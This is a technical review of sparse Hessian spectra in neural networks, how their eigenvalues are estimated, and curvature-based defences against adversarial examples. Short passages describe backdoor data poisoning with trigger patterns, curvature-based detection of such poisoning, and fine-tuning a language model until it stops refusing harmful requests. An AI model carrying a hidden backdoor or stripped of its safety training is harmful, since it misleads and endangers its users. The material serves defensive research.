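# The sparse Hessian spectrum of neural networks and defences that target high-curvature directions

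## The two Hessians of a neural network and the claim about robustness

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It describes how the loss curves at a point, meaning how the slope, or gradient, changes nearby. Researchers usually find that a few of the Hessian's eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero, so the loss curves sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest.

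The pattern may help defend image classifiers, which fail on pictures that someone has altered by amounts too small to see. The standard defence takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed flattening the loss only along the sharp directions, because "only a few eigenvalues are large". Work on poisoned training data and on language models that lose their safety training uses similar reasoning. Whether the reasoning holds depends partly on which of a network's two Hessians is meant.

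### Slope, bend and eigenvalue

A neural network maps an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine this mapping. The loss ℓ is small when the network assigns a high probability to the right label, and training lowers it by changing the weights in many thousands of small steps against the gradient.

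Take a loss with only two variables:

ℓ(x₁, x₂) = 2.5x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂²

Its gradient is g = (5x₁ + 4x₂, 4x₁ + 5x₂), which is zero at the origin. Differentiating again gives the Hessian H, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). A Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. Here they are the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 9 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1.

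An eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Moving one unit from the origin along the first diagonal raises the loss by ½ · 9 = 4.5, while moving one unit along the other raises it by 0.5. The surface is a valley with steep walls and a gently rising floor. The curvature along any other direction v is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, which Grosse writes as vᵀHv / vᵀv in the lecture notes *Taylor Approximations*. Along the x₁ axis it is 5.

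This Hessian is the same everywhere, but most Hessians depend on the point at which they are calculated. For f = sin(x₁) + x₁²x₂³, the worked example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices*, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at (0, 1) but roughly 10 and −2.9 at (1, 1). The negative eigenvalue means that the surface bends downwards in the corresponding direction.

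Together the gradient and the Hessian predict the loss nearby. For a small step r away from x,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

The middle term gives the effect of the slope, and the last gives the effect of the curvature, which grows with the square of the step size. If the unit eigenvectors are uᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ, the last term equals ½ Σ λᵢ(uᵢᵀr)². For a small step along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero, this term is close to zero, so only the slope term can contribute much. The approximation holds only for small r, and how small r must be for a real network has to be measured.

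### One matrix for the weights, one for every input

The loss depends on the weights and on the data. The weight-space Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, compute it over the entire training set, so there is one matrix for a given set of weights and a given dataset. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Most of their networks had at least ten million weights, which means at least a hundred trillion entries, and large language models have billions of weights. Researchers therefore multiply the matrix by chosen vectors without ever writing it out. Each of these Hessian-vector products takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

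The input-space Hessian contains the second derivatives with respect to one input, with the weights held fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 variables. Its Hessian therefore has about 9.4 million entries, which fit easily in memory. Each image has its own Hessian, so a published input-space spectrum is normally an average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over 100 test images.

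The literature on robustness uses "Hessian" for both matrices without specifying which. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) is about derivatives with respect to the input, while *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tracks the diagonal of the weight-space Hessian. Two papers on nearly the same subject can therefore use "curvature" for quantities that have no fixed relation to each other.

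Which Hessian matters depends on what an attacker can change. If someone alters an image, the weights stay fixed and the relevant Hessian is the one with respect to the input. The Hessian with respect to the weights matters when an attacker changes the weights, for example by training a language model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out that changing an input affects the loss on one example, whereas changing the weights can affect the loss on all of them.

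Data poisoning involves both the weight-space and the input-space Hessian. Typically, an attacker adds pictures with a small mark and a wrong label to the training data, so that the trained network gives that label to any picture with the mark. This is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. The poisoned examples affect the network by shifting its weights. Grosse describes a tool for estimating such shifts, the influence function, which uses weight-space curvature to predict how a model's outputs would change if the training data changed slightly. In practice, it uses only the Gauss–Newton term of the curvature, the part that remains when the network is treated as linear in its weights. Because the trained network reacts to the trigger as a pattern in the input, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) proposes the input-space Hessian as a test for poisoning. *Safety-Efficacy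 Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) reports that in deliberately poisoned image classifiers, the top eigenvector of this matrix came to look like the trigger once the share of poisoned pictures was large enough.

### Attacks, defences and how to score them

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies very close to one the network classifies correctly. The difference between the two inputs, called the perturbation, is commonly measured in two ways. Its ℓ2 size is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values by this amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.7.

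The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the permitted region if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓℓ))

where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, for example, use ten steps of size 2/255 within the limit of 8/255.

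Adversarial training defends a network by training it on images perturbed by an attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed this as a two-layer problem: find the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each example is the highest that a permitted perturbation can produce. In practice, PGD finds the perturbation and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the perturbed image. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacker they tried, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network under twenty steps of PGD. Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step needs its own backward pass through the network (the computation that yields a gradient). A strong attack takes around ten steps for each training update, so a defence that avoided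 them would save most of the computing time.

Figures like 46% are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, within a stated perturbation size. This measure can overestimate the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within that size, but not underestimate it, because an attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the network.

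Gradient masking widens that gap. A defence masks gradients when attacks that follow its gradients miss adversarial examples that still exist nearby. This can happen unintentionally. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but the probability of the chosen label rounds to one, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD failed for this reason; dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference, concluded that seven relied on masking, and broke six of those completely and one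 partially. Masking also comes in degrees, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), so a defence's score may come partly from masking and partly from real robustness.

Croce and Hein addressed this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the evaluator. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, does not, so gradient masking doesn't protect against it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. Robustness figures based on PGD alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

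### The claim in three steps

The argument that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave for CURE, their curvature-penalising training method, concerns the input-space Hessian. It comes down to this:

1. Few of the eigenvalues are large.
2. Curvature harms robustness.
3. So penalising curvature along the top eigendirections buys most of the robustness at little cost.

The evidence for sparsity is a plot of the sorted eigenvalues, in which a few of the 3,072 tower over the rest.

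Under the quadratic approximation, curvature reduces the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Suppose the loss on an image must rise by 1 before the network changes its answer, and that it rises with slope 1 in the attacker's direction. With no curvature, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. With curvature 4, the required length r satisfies r + 2r² = 1, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) also proves a theorem relating robustness to the size of the input-space Hessian.

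A natural penalty on curvature in all directions is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are 1 and 3,062 are 0.01, the ten large ones contribute 97% of that sum. Each penalised direction requires an extra backward pass, so penalising ten directions is practical when penalising three thousand is not, and penalising a single well-chosen direction takes even less computation.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Sparsity depends on the network and on how it is measured. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large isolated eigenvalues of the weight-space Hessian almost disappear in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals between layers. In the hypothetical spectrum above, the ten large eigenvalues account for 97% of the sum of squared eigenvalues but only a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues themselves.

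High curvature may not be what makes a given network fragile. A linear loss has no curvature, but if it is steep enough, a tiny perturbation can still push the image over the threshold. The theorem in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* also concerns curvature throughout a region around the image, and low curvature at the image itself guarantees little about the rest of that region. For backdoors, Granziol uses a simplified model of a wide network to derive the main curvature that a poison induces at a triggered input as (d²/s⁴) · (Δf)², where Δf is how far the poison shifts the output, d is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training examples, and s is the distance over which the model's outputs vary. When d is far smaller than s, this curvature approaches zero even though the poison works at full strength.

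Even if the spectrum is sparse and the curvature harmful, the penalty can still fail. The sharp directions differ from image to image and change during training, so flattening the loss along one of them may leave it sharp along another, and may also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The ranking of the directions is also unreliable. In one series of Granziol's poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, the eigenvector that best matched the trigger ranked third at one poisoning rate, second at slightly higher rates, and first only at the highest. A defence that examined only the top direction would have caught the trigger at the highest rate but perhaps not at the others.

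The argument about inputs also does not carry over directly to weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a large drop in input-space curvature after adversarial training, but in weight space adversarial training seems to raise curvature. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) cites experiments in which it sharpened the loss, and Xu and Zhang found much higher top weight-space eigenvalues after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Their comparison is imperfect because they measured the curvature of the loss on attacked images in one case and on clean images in the other. They argue that a robust network needs a few sharp weight directions to keep its sensitivity to the input low. They also found that a method that holds those eigenvalues down improves robustness on unseen images, though it appears to flatten the loss too much and fits the training data less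 well.

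## How the eigenvalues are measured, and what counts as a sparse spectrum

Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weight-space Hessian would take up about 400 terabytes for a network with ten million weights and about 20 billion terabytes for a language model with 70 billion. Computing all its eigenvalues would also take time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Researchers instead estimate the eigenvalues from a modest number of Hessian-vector products, and how many large ones they find depends partly on the method they use.

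### Hessian-vector products

The exact method, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, differentiates twice. Compute the gradient g, take its dot product with the chosen vector v to get a single number, and differentiate that number. Because v is constant,

∇(gᵀv) = Hv

In the two-variable loss of the previous section, g = (5x₁ + 4x₂, 4x₁ + 5x₂). With v = (1, 0), the dot product of g and v is 5x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (5, 4), which is the first column of the Hessian. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for training, does the same calculation for a real network.

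Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, say that a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as one backward pass, while *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes that it takes a fixed multiple of the time for a gradient, typically five. The time and memory needed also depend on how two modes of differentiation are combined. Forward mode carries derivatives from a network's inputs to its outputs, and reverse mode carries them back. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), three of the four combinations take similar time, but forward mode on top of forward mode is prohibitively slow. Forward mode on top of reverse mode needs slightly less memory than reverse on reverse.

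The alternative is to compare gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here L is the loss over the dataset, θ are the weights, v has length one and ε is a small step. This finite-difference method requires two gradient computations and no second differentiation. For images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a one-sided version, which compares the gradient at x + hz with the gradient at x. It needs only one extra gradient computation if the gradient at x is already available.

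The exact method is hard to apply to large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that the fast code for attention, a central operation in these models, typically doesn't support second derivatives. The usual software for splitting a model across GPUs also discards the record of the calculation that a second differentiation needs. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, avoided both problems by switching off the fast attention code and placing whole layers on different GPUs. This was slower because only one GPU works at a time. For a model with 70 billion weights, Granziol budgeted 24 GPU-hours for each product.

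Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used finite differences. Each GPU shifts its own share of the weights by εv and joins in an ordinary gradient calculation, then repeats this with a shift of −εv from the original weights. On a model with 32 billion weights and eight GPUs, a Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds for 80 text sequences, while HessFormer took 90 seconds for 32, so the finite-difference method was about ten times as fast per sequence. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, going from one GPU to eight cut the time from 12.4 seconds to 2.2. The largest model they measured had about 120 billion weights.

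### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result. Each multiplication stretches the part along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part along the top eigenvector comes to dominate. In the two-variable example, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the curvature along a starting vector of (1, 0) is 5. One multiplication gives (5, 4), with curvature 8.90, and a second gives (41, 40), with curvature 8.999. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, and Kalra and colleagues warn that iterative methods can need hundreds of multiplications by H and sometimes fail to converge.

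Subspace iteration finds several eigenvalues at once by repeatedly multiplying a group of vectors by the Hessian, keeping them perpendicular so that they do not all converge to the same direction. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) uses 128 rounds with one vector per class, which means 1,280 products for a ten-class problem. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses a related technique based on random projections to compute more than 1,000 eigenvalues and their eigenvectors for networks with over ten million weights.

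Power iteration throws away every vector but the last. The Lanczos algorithm makes use of all of them. At step k it multiplies the newest vector q_k by H, subtracts the parts that lie along q_k and the vector before it, and rescales the remainder to length one:

β_{k+1} q_{k+1} = Hq_k − α_k q_k − β_k q_{k−1}, with α_k = q_kᵀHq_k

After m steps, the numbers α and β form a small m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Its eigenvalues are quick to compute, and the outermost ones approximate the outermost eigenvalues of H. Granziol and Juarev measured an overhead of less than 2% on top of the Hessian-vector products.

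Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends this to the whole density, meaning the share of eigenvalues near each value. A random vector of length one points partly along every eigenvector. If there are n eigenvectors, each accounts on average for 1/n of the squared length. The share of squared length that belongs to a range of eigenvalues therefore approximates the share of eigenvalues in that range. The procedure estimates these shares as follows:

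1. Draw a random vector v and run m Lanczos steps from it.
2. Take the m eigenvalues of the small matrix as positions, and the squared first entry of each of its eigenvectors as that position's weight.
3. Replace each position by a narrow bell curve, multiplied by the weight, and add the curves.
4. Repeat with other random vectors and average.

The positions and weights reproduce vᵀHʲv exactly for every power j up to 2m − 1, so a few dozen can describe millions of eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the procedure on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to calculate every eigenvalue directly. With 90 steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. A method based on Chebyshev polynomials lost almost all the detail with the same number of products. For a network with at least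 ten million parameters on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, 90 steps took about 20 hours, roughly half as long as training.

The trace and Frobenius norm of a Hessian H can be estimated without computing its eigenvalues. If z is a random vector whose entries are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average of zᵀHz is the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The average of ‖Hz‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of input-space Hessians from 100 random vectors, using normally distributed entries instead.

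The table gives the typical amount of computation, counting each Hessian-vector product as two gradient computations. In weight space, each gradient is an average over the whole dataset or a large sample of it.

| Quantity | Products | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, power iteration | tens to hundreds | up to several hundred |
| Ten largest eigenvalues, 128 rounds of subspace iteration | 1,280 | 2,560 |
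| Density, 90 Lanczos steps, one random vector | 90 | 180 |
| Density, 90 Lanczos steps, ten random vectors | 900 | 1,800 |
| Trace or Frobenius norm, 100 random vectors | 100 | 200 |
| Entire input-space Hessian of one CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 6,144 |

Kalra and colleagues avoid gradients of this kind. They search along the direction of the next training update for the shortest step that raises the loss, which takes five or six loss evaluations. Dividing 2 by that step size gives a measure of curvature, which they tracked in models with up to 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this measure is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue or show how many large eigenvalues there are.

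### The step size sets the scale

Granziol and Juarev bound the error of a finite-difference product by

(ε²/6) ‖∇(D_v³L)‖ + O((ε_mach/ε) ‖∇L‖)

where D_v³L is the third derivative of the loss along v, and ε_mach is the relative rounding error of the number format. A long step makes the first term large because the curvature changes along the way. A short step makes the second term large because the two gradients are almost equal, so subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. The best compromise is

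ε* ≈ (ε_mach ‖∇L‖ / ‖∇(D_v³L)‖)^(1/3)

For 32-bit numbers, the recommended step size is 10⁻³ to 10⁻², with an expected error around 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the recommended step size is 10⁻¹, with an expected error around 10⁻².

Shorter steps worked better in their own experiment. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, clear outliers appeared only for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Someone who used the upper end of the recommended range would have concluded that this model had no outliers. The formula depends on a ratio of norms that varies between models, and if the higher-derivative norm is a thousand times larger than assumed, the best step is ten times shorter. A measurement at a single step size is therefore weak evidence for or against outliers.

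They also found that storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 hardly changed the spectrum, but this does not mean that the whole calculation can run in that format. A step of 10⁻³ spread over 160 million weights moves a typical weight by about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so it would usually round such a change away.

Exact differentiation needs no step size, but it measures curvature only at a single point, which is a problem for the many image classifiers that use the ReLU function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is always 0 or 1, and *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives that its second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the kink. Plotted against the pixels, each of the network's output scores, or logits, is made of flat pieces joined at creases, so its exact Hessian is zero at almost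 every image.

The loss still curves because converting logits into probabilities is nonlinear. With ten classes, however, that conversion can produce at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so exact differentiation would give a ReLU classifier a sparse input-space spectrum regardless of how it was trained.

Finite differences detect the creases, but the result depends on the step size. Suppose the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a crease half a unit away. A one-sided difference with a step of 0.1 gives a curvature of 0, a step of 1 gives 1, and a step of 2 gives 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step deliberately, because an attacker also moves a finite distance and very local curvature may be irrelevant. That reasoning is sound, but they report a step size only for their training method, not for the plotted spectrum they use as evidence for sparsity.

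Creases also affect curvature in weight space. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, distinguishes the Hessian that automatic differentiation returns, which holds every ReLU in its current state, from the curvature of the loss averaged over the data, which includes the effect of crossing creases. In ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, these crossings accounted for most of the change in loss that the slope and the exact Hessian did not explain. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) compares Hessian-based measures with the average rise in loss under random weight changes of a finite size, and reports that the two kinds can differ substantially in how well they explain performance on unseen data.

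### Ghosts, sampling noise and poor resolution

The vectors in the Lanczos algorithm are perpendicular in theory, but rounding errors gradually tilt them towards one another. The algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again and lists it as a new one. These duplicates, called ghosts, can make a single outlier look like a cluster.

Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents ghosts, but it requires storing every vector. For the 90 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues used, this takes as much memory as 90 copies of the network. Papyan skipped this correction, kept three vectors in memory and ran on one GPU. Ghosts appeared, but the overall density was still accurate on artificial matrices with known eigenvalues. Ghosts are a bigger problem when counting outliers. Granziol found several within 25 steps in a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and so recommended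 fewer than 20 steps and often used 10 for the largest models.

Ten steps estimate only ten positions in the spectrum, even when the matrix has billions of eigenvalues, and most of those positions are at the extremes. Papyan used far more steps, but still attributed an apparent gap in one bulk to stopping too early. Finding the outliers first and subtracting them from the matrix let the remaining steps resolve the bulk.

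Computing the Hessian on a sample of the data adds another error. The result equals the full-data Hessian plus noise, which broadens the spectrum and can push eigenvalues outwards. For a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, Granziol saw negative eigenvalues disappear when the sample of its training data grew. But for Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev found that 30 times more data made no meaningful difference. In a different language model, on news text, Granziol counted more outliers as the sample grew, so a small sample can also hide them.

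All the products must also come from the same matrix. Random image flips, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and the order of the data can change the Hessian from one step to the next. Ghorbani and colleagues removed every such source of randomness and added up the products in 64-bit precision.

### The block-diagonal shortcut

Many methods save computation by assuming that the weight-space Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning that its entries for pairs of weights in different layers are zero. To test this, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the product with the vector set to zero outside one layer. If the assumption held, the two results would agree within that layer.

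They did not. In Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers, the difference averaged 94% of the full result's length. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.31. Each layer's own block therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the squared length, and other layers for the rest.

A coding model with 1.3 billion weights gave an even larger error, 121%, and a cosine of 0.004. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as strong coupling between layers, but noise seems a better explanation. The reported numbers imply that a layer's own contribution was about two-thirds as long as the full result and perpendicular to it. Coupling would produce this only if the other layers cancelled each layer's own contribution almost exactly, even though the entries of the random vector are independent. Independent errors in the two products would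 produce the same pattern without any such cancellation. The Qwen figures do not have this problem, and they are enough to show that the shortcut can be badly wrong. However, they were measured on random directions, so they do not show how well a block-diagonal method would find the top eigendirections.

### Four measures of concentration

Even a perfectly measured spectrum can count as sparse or not, depending on the definition. Four measures are common:

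- The number of outliers counts the eigenvalues that stand clear of the bulk. It requires a decision about how large a gap is enough.
- The top-k share of the trace is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of them all.
- The top-k share of the squared Frobenius norm is the same ratio for squared eigenvalues.
- The effective rank estimates how many directions carry the curvature. It has several definitions, including the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the squared trace divided by the squared Frobenius norm.

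If an input-space Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, five equal to 100 and the rest equal to 0.2, its trace is 500 + 613.4 = 1,113.4 and its squared Frobenius norm is 50,000 + 122.7 = 50,122.7.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Outliers | 5 of 3,072 |
| Top-five share of the trace | 45% |
| Top-five share of the squared Frobenius norm | 99.8% |
| Effective rank, trace / largest eigenvalue | 11 |
| Effective rank, trace² / squared Frobenius norm | 25 |

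The small eigenvalues contribute almost nothing to the sum of squares, but they matter in the plain sum because there are so many of them. Another definition of effective rank, based on the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the trace, gives 342.

The trace is the better guide to the effect of ordinary noise. For random noise of length r, curvature raises the loss on average by ½r² times the trace divided by 3,072, or ½r² × 0.36, and flattening the top five directions would remove less than half of that increase. The squared Frobenius norm is the better guide to whether penalising a few directions could stop an attack that relies on curvature, because an attacker can choose the direction. If flattening the top five left the other directions unchanged, the highest curvature available to the attacker would fall from 100 to 0.2.

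The trace can understate curvature because negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones. In one ImageNet network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues almost cancelled the positive ones, so the trace was close to zero even though the loss was far from flat. They summed absolute values instead, and found that eigenvalues very close to zero made up almost half the total in a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation.

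In models with billions of parameters, rounding error can affect how sparse the spectrum appears. Granziol lists the positions and weights for two runs on the model with 70 billion parameters. In both, a single position near zero holds practically all the weight, at 0.0145 in the first run and 0.0000011 in the second. When positions are multiplied by their weights, the remaining positions account for about 0.06% of the summed absolute eigenvalues in the first run and 46% in the second, but for more than 99.9% of the summed squares in both. The largest eigenvalues are around 80,000 in size, and 32-bit rounding errors on that scale are about 0.01, so the 0.0145 may be mostly error. Granziol expects most repetitions to resemble the second run, and leaves open whether the bulk eigenvalues are exactly zero or only very small.

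## What has been measured in weight space

The first detailed measurements used networks so small that researchers could compute every eigenvalue. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained a classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its weight-space Hessian had 1,600 eigenvalues with two hidden units (the units between input and output) and 7,960 with ten. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and adding hidden units mainly added more near zero. Replacing the digits with random patterns while keeping the same architecture produced a very different spectrum.

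Sagun and colleagues then tried a simpler task, telling apart points from two clouds in a plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The networks had between 18 and 434 weights, and at every size two eigenvalues were well separated from the rest. Widening the clouds until they overlapped raised those two eigenvalues by far more than they varied across 5,000 random starting points. The pattern also held with a different loss function. They concluded that the bulk of eigenvalues near zero reflects the size of the network, while the outliers reflect the data.

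In 2017, Sagun and other co-authors extended this work to data with more classes. According to Papyan, their networks had two hidden layers of 30 units for artificial data and one hidden layer of 70 units for MNIST. The number of outliers roughly matched the number of classes, or one fewer. These networks had only thousands of weights, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for networks used in practice.

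### Networks with millions of weights

Papyan measured the Hessian spectrum of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. In every case, the spectrum had a bulk and about as many outliers as there were classes. This held whether the Hessian was averaged over training or test images, though the two Hessians differed clearly in magnitude. Some negative eigenvalues remained after hundreds of passes through the training data.

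The outliers came from the Gauss–Newton term, which grew during training, peaked at about the time the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank. By the end of training, it could be negligible next to the rest of the Hessian. A spectrum measured near the peak can therefore look much more concentrated than one measured in the same network after training.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum from the first training step. Their smallest network, a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights, started with large negative eigenvalues, but these had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. At step 40,000 the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the large eigenvalues shrank. This contradicted a common expectation that smaller updates let a network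 settle into sharper valleys.

At the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 were still almost as large in total as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449, on the scale that Ghorbani and colleagues used). They suspect that the negative eigenvalues in earlier work were tiny because the datasets were easy. A network can fit all of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and so reach a loss near zero, but even a much larger network fails to do this on ImageNet.

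### Batch normalisation and the missing outliers

The main disagreement between these measurements concerns batch normalisation. To confirm that it suppresses outlier eigenvalues, Ghorbani and colleagues added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. Without it, the outliers grew large and moved far from the bulk in a VGG network and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

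Batch normalisation usually rescales signals using the mean and spread of the current small batch of images. Ghorbani and colleagues also trained a ResNet-32 that used the mean and spread of the full dataset instead. The outliers came back and training became much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about as large as before, but its distance from the other eigenvalues had changed. The size of the top eigenvalue alone is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the curvature is.

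Yet Papyan found clear outliers in networks that had batch normalisation. The conflict may come partly from how Ghorbani and colleagues measured outliers. For ten classes, they divided the largest eigenvalue by the tenth largest. If a network has nine outliers, this ratio compares the largest outlier with the edge of the bulk. If the network has ten, as Papyan's count suggests, the ratio compares the largest outlier with the smallest, and it can be modest even when all ten are far above the bulk.

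The batch-normalisation statistics used during the measurement may also matter. After training, a network normally uses fixed averages instead of the current batch's statistics. If Papyan's spectra were computed this way, they would resemble the full-dataset version in which Ghorbani and colleagues saw the outliers return. Either way, anyone who plans to penalise a few directions in a modern network first has to measure that network in the mode in which the defence will run.

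Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also affect the spectrum. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from a ResNet-32, all the eigenvalues moved towards zero, although earlier visualisations had suggested that residual connections smooth the loss.

### A ResNet-50 in 2026

In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, reaching 84.9% test accuracy. They then estimated Hessian eigenvalues with ten Lanczos steps on 128 images. Eight eigenvalues stood out, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5. The ninth was about zero and the tenth was −1.1, which they attributed to noise. They report a median eigenvalue of 0.0134 for the bulk, so the largest eigenvalue was about 62,000 times the median.

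The theory they test predicts nine clear outliers for ten classes, plus a smaller tenth. They explain the missing ninth as a direction whose curvature happens to be as low as the bulk's. Their repeat measurements make this doubtful, because the ninth eigenvalue was 42.9 with 512 images and around 55 with smaller samples.

| Rank | 128 images, main run | 512 images | 522 divided by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
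| 1 | 828.6 | 522.0 | 522 |
| 2 | 577.8 | 296.0 | 261 |
| 3 | 310.7 | 262.0 | 174 |
| 4 | 243.5 | 175.9 | 131 |
| 5 | 153.2 | 139.4 | 104 |
| 6 | 112.5 | 95.7 | 87 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 75 |
| 8 | 20.5 | 58.4 | 65 |
| 9 | about 0 | 42.9 | 58 |

At least one of the ten Lanczos positions has to represent the bulk, so the procedure could find at most nine outliers. Its finding of eight or nine is therefore weak support for a rule that predicts nine.

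The sample size affected the directions as well as the eigenvalues. Vigna and Bontemps compared the nine-dimensional space spanned by the top eigenvectors at 128 images with the same space at 512. The angles between the two spaces averaged 24° and reached 59°. A vector tilted out of a space by 24° keeps about 83% of its squared length inside it, which falls to about 27% at 59°. Individual eigenvectors were even less stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64. A defence that estimates its directions from one small batch will often penalise the wrong ones, at least for the smaller outliers.

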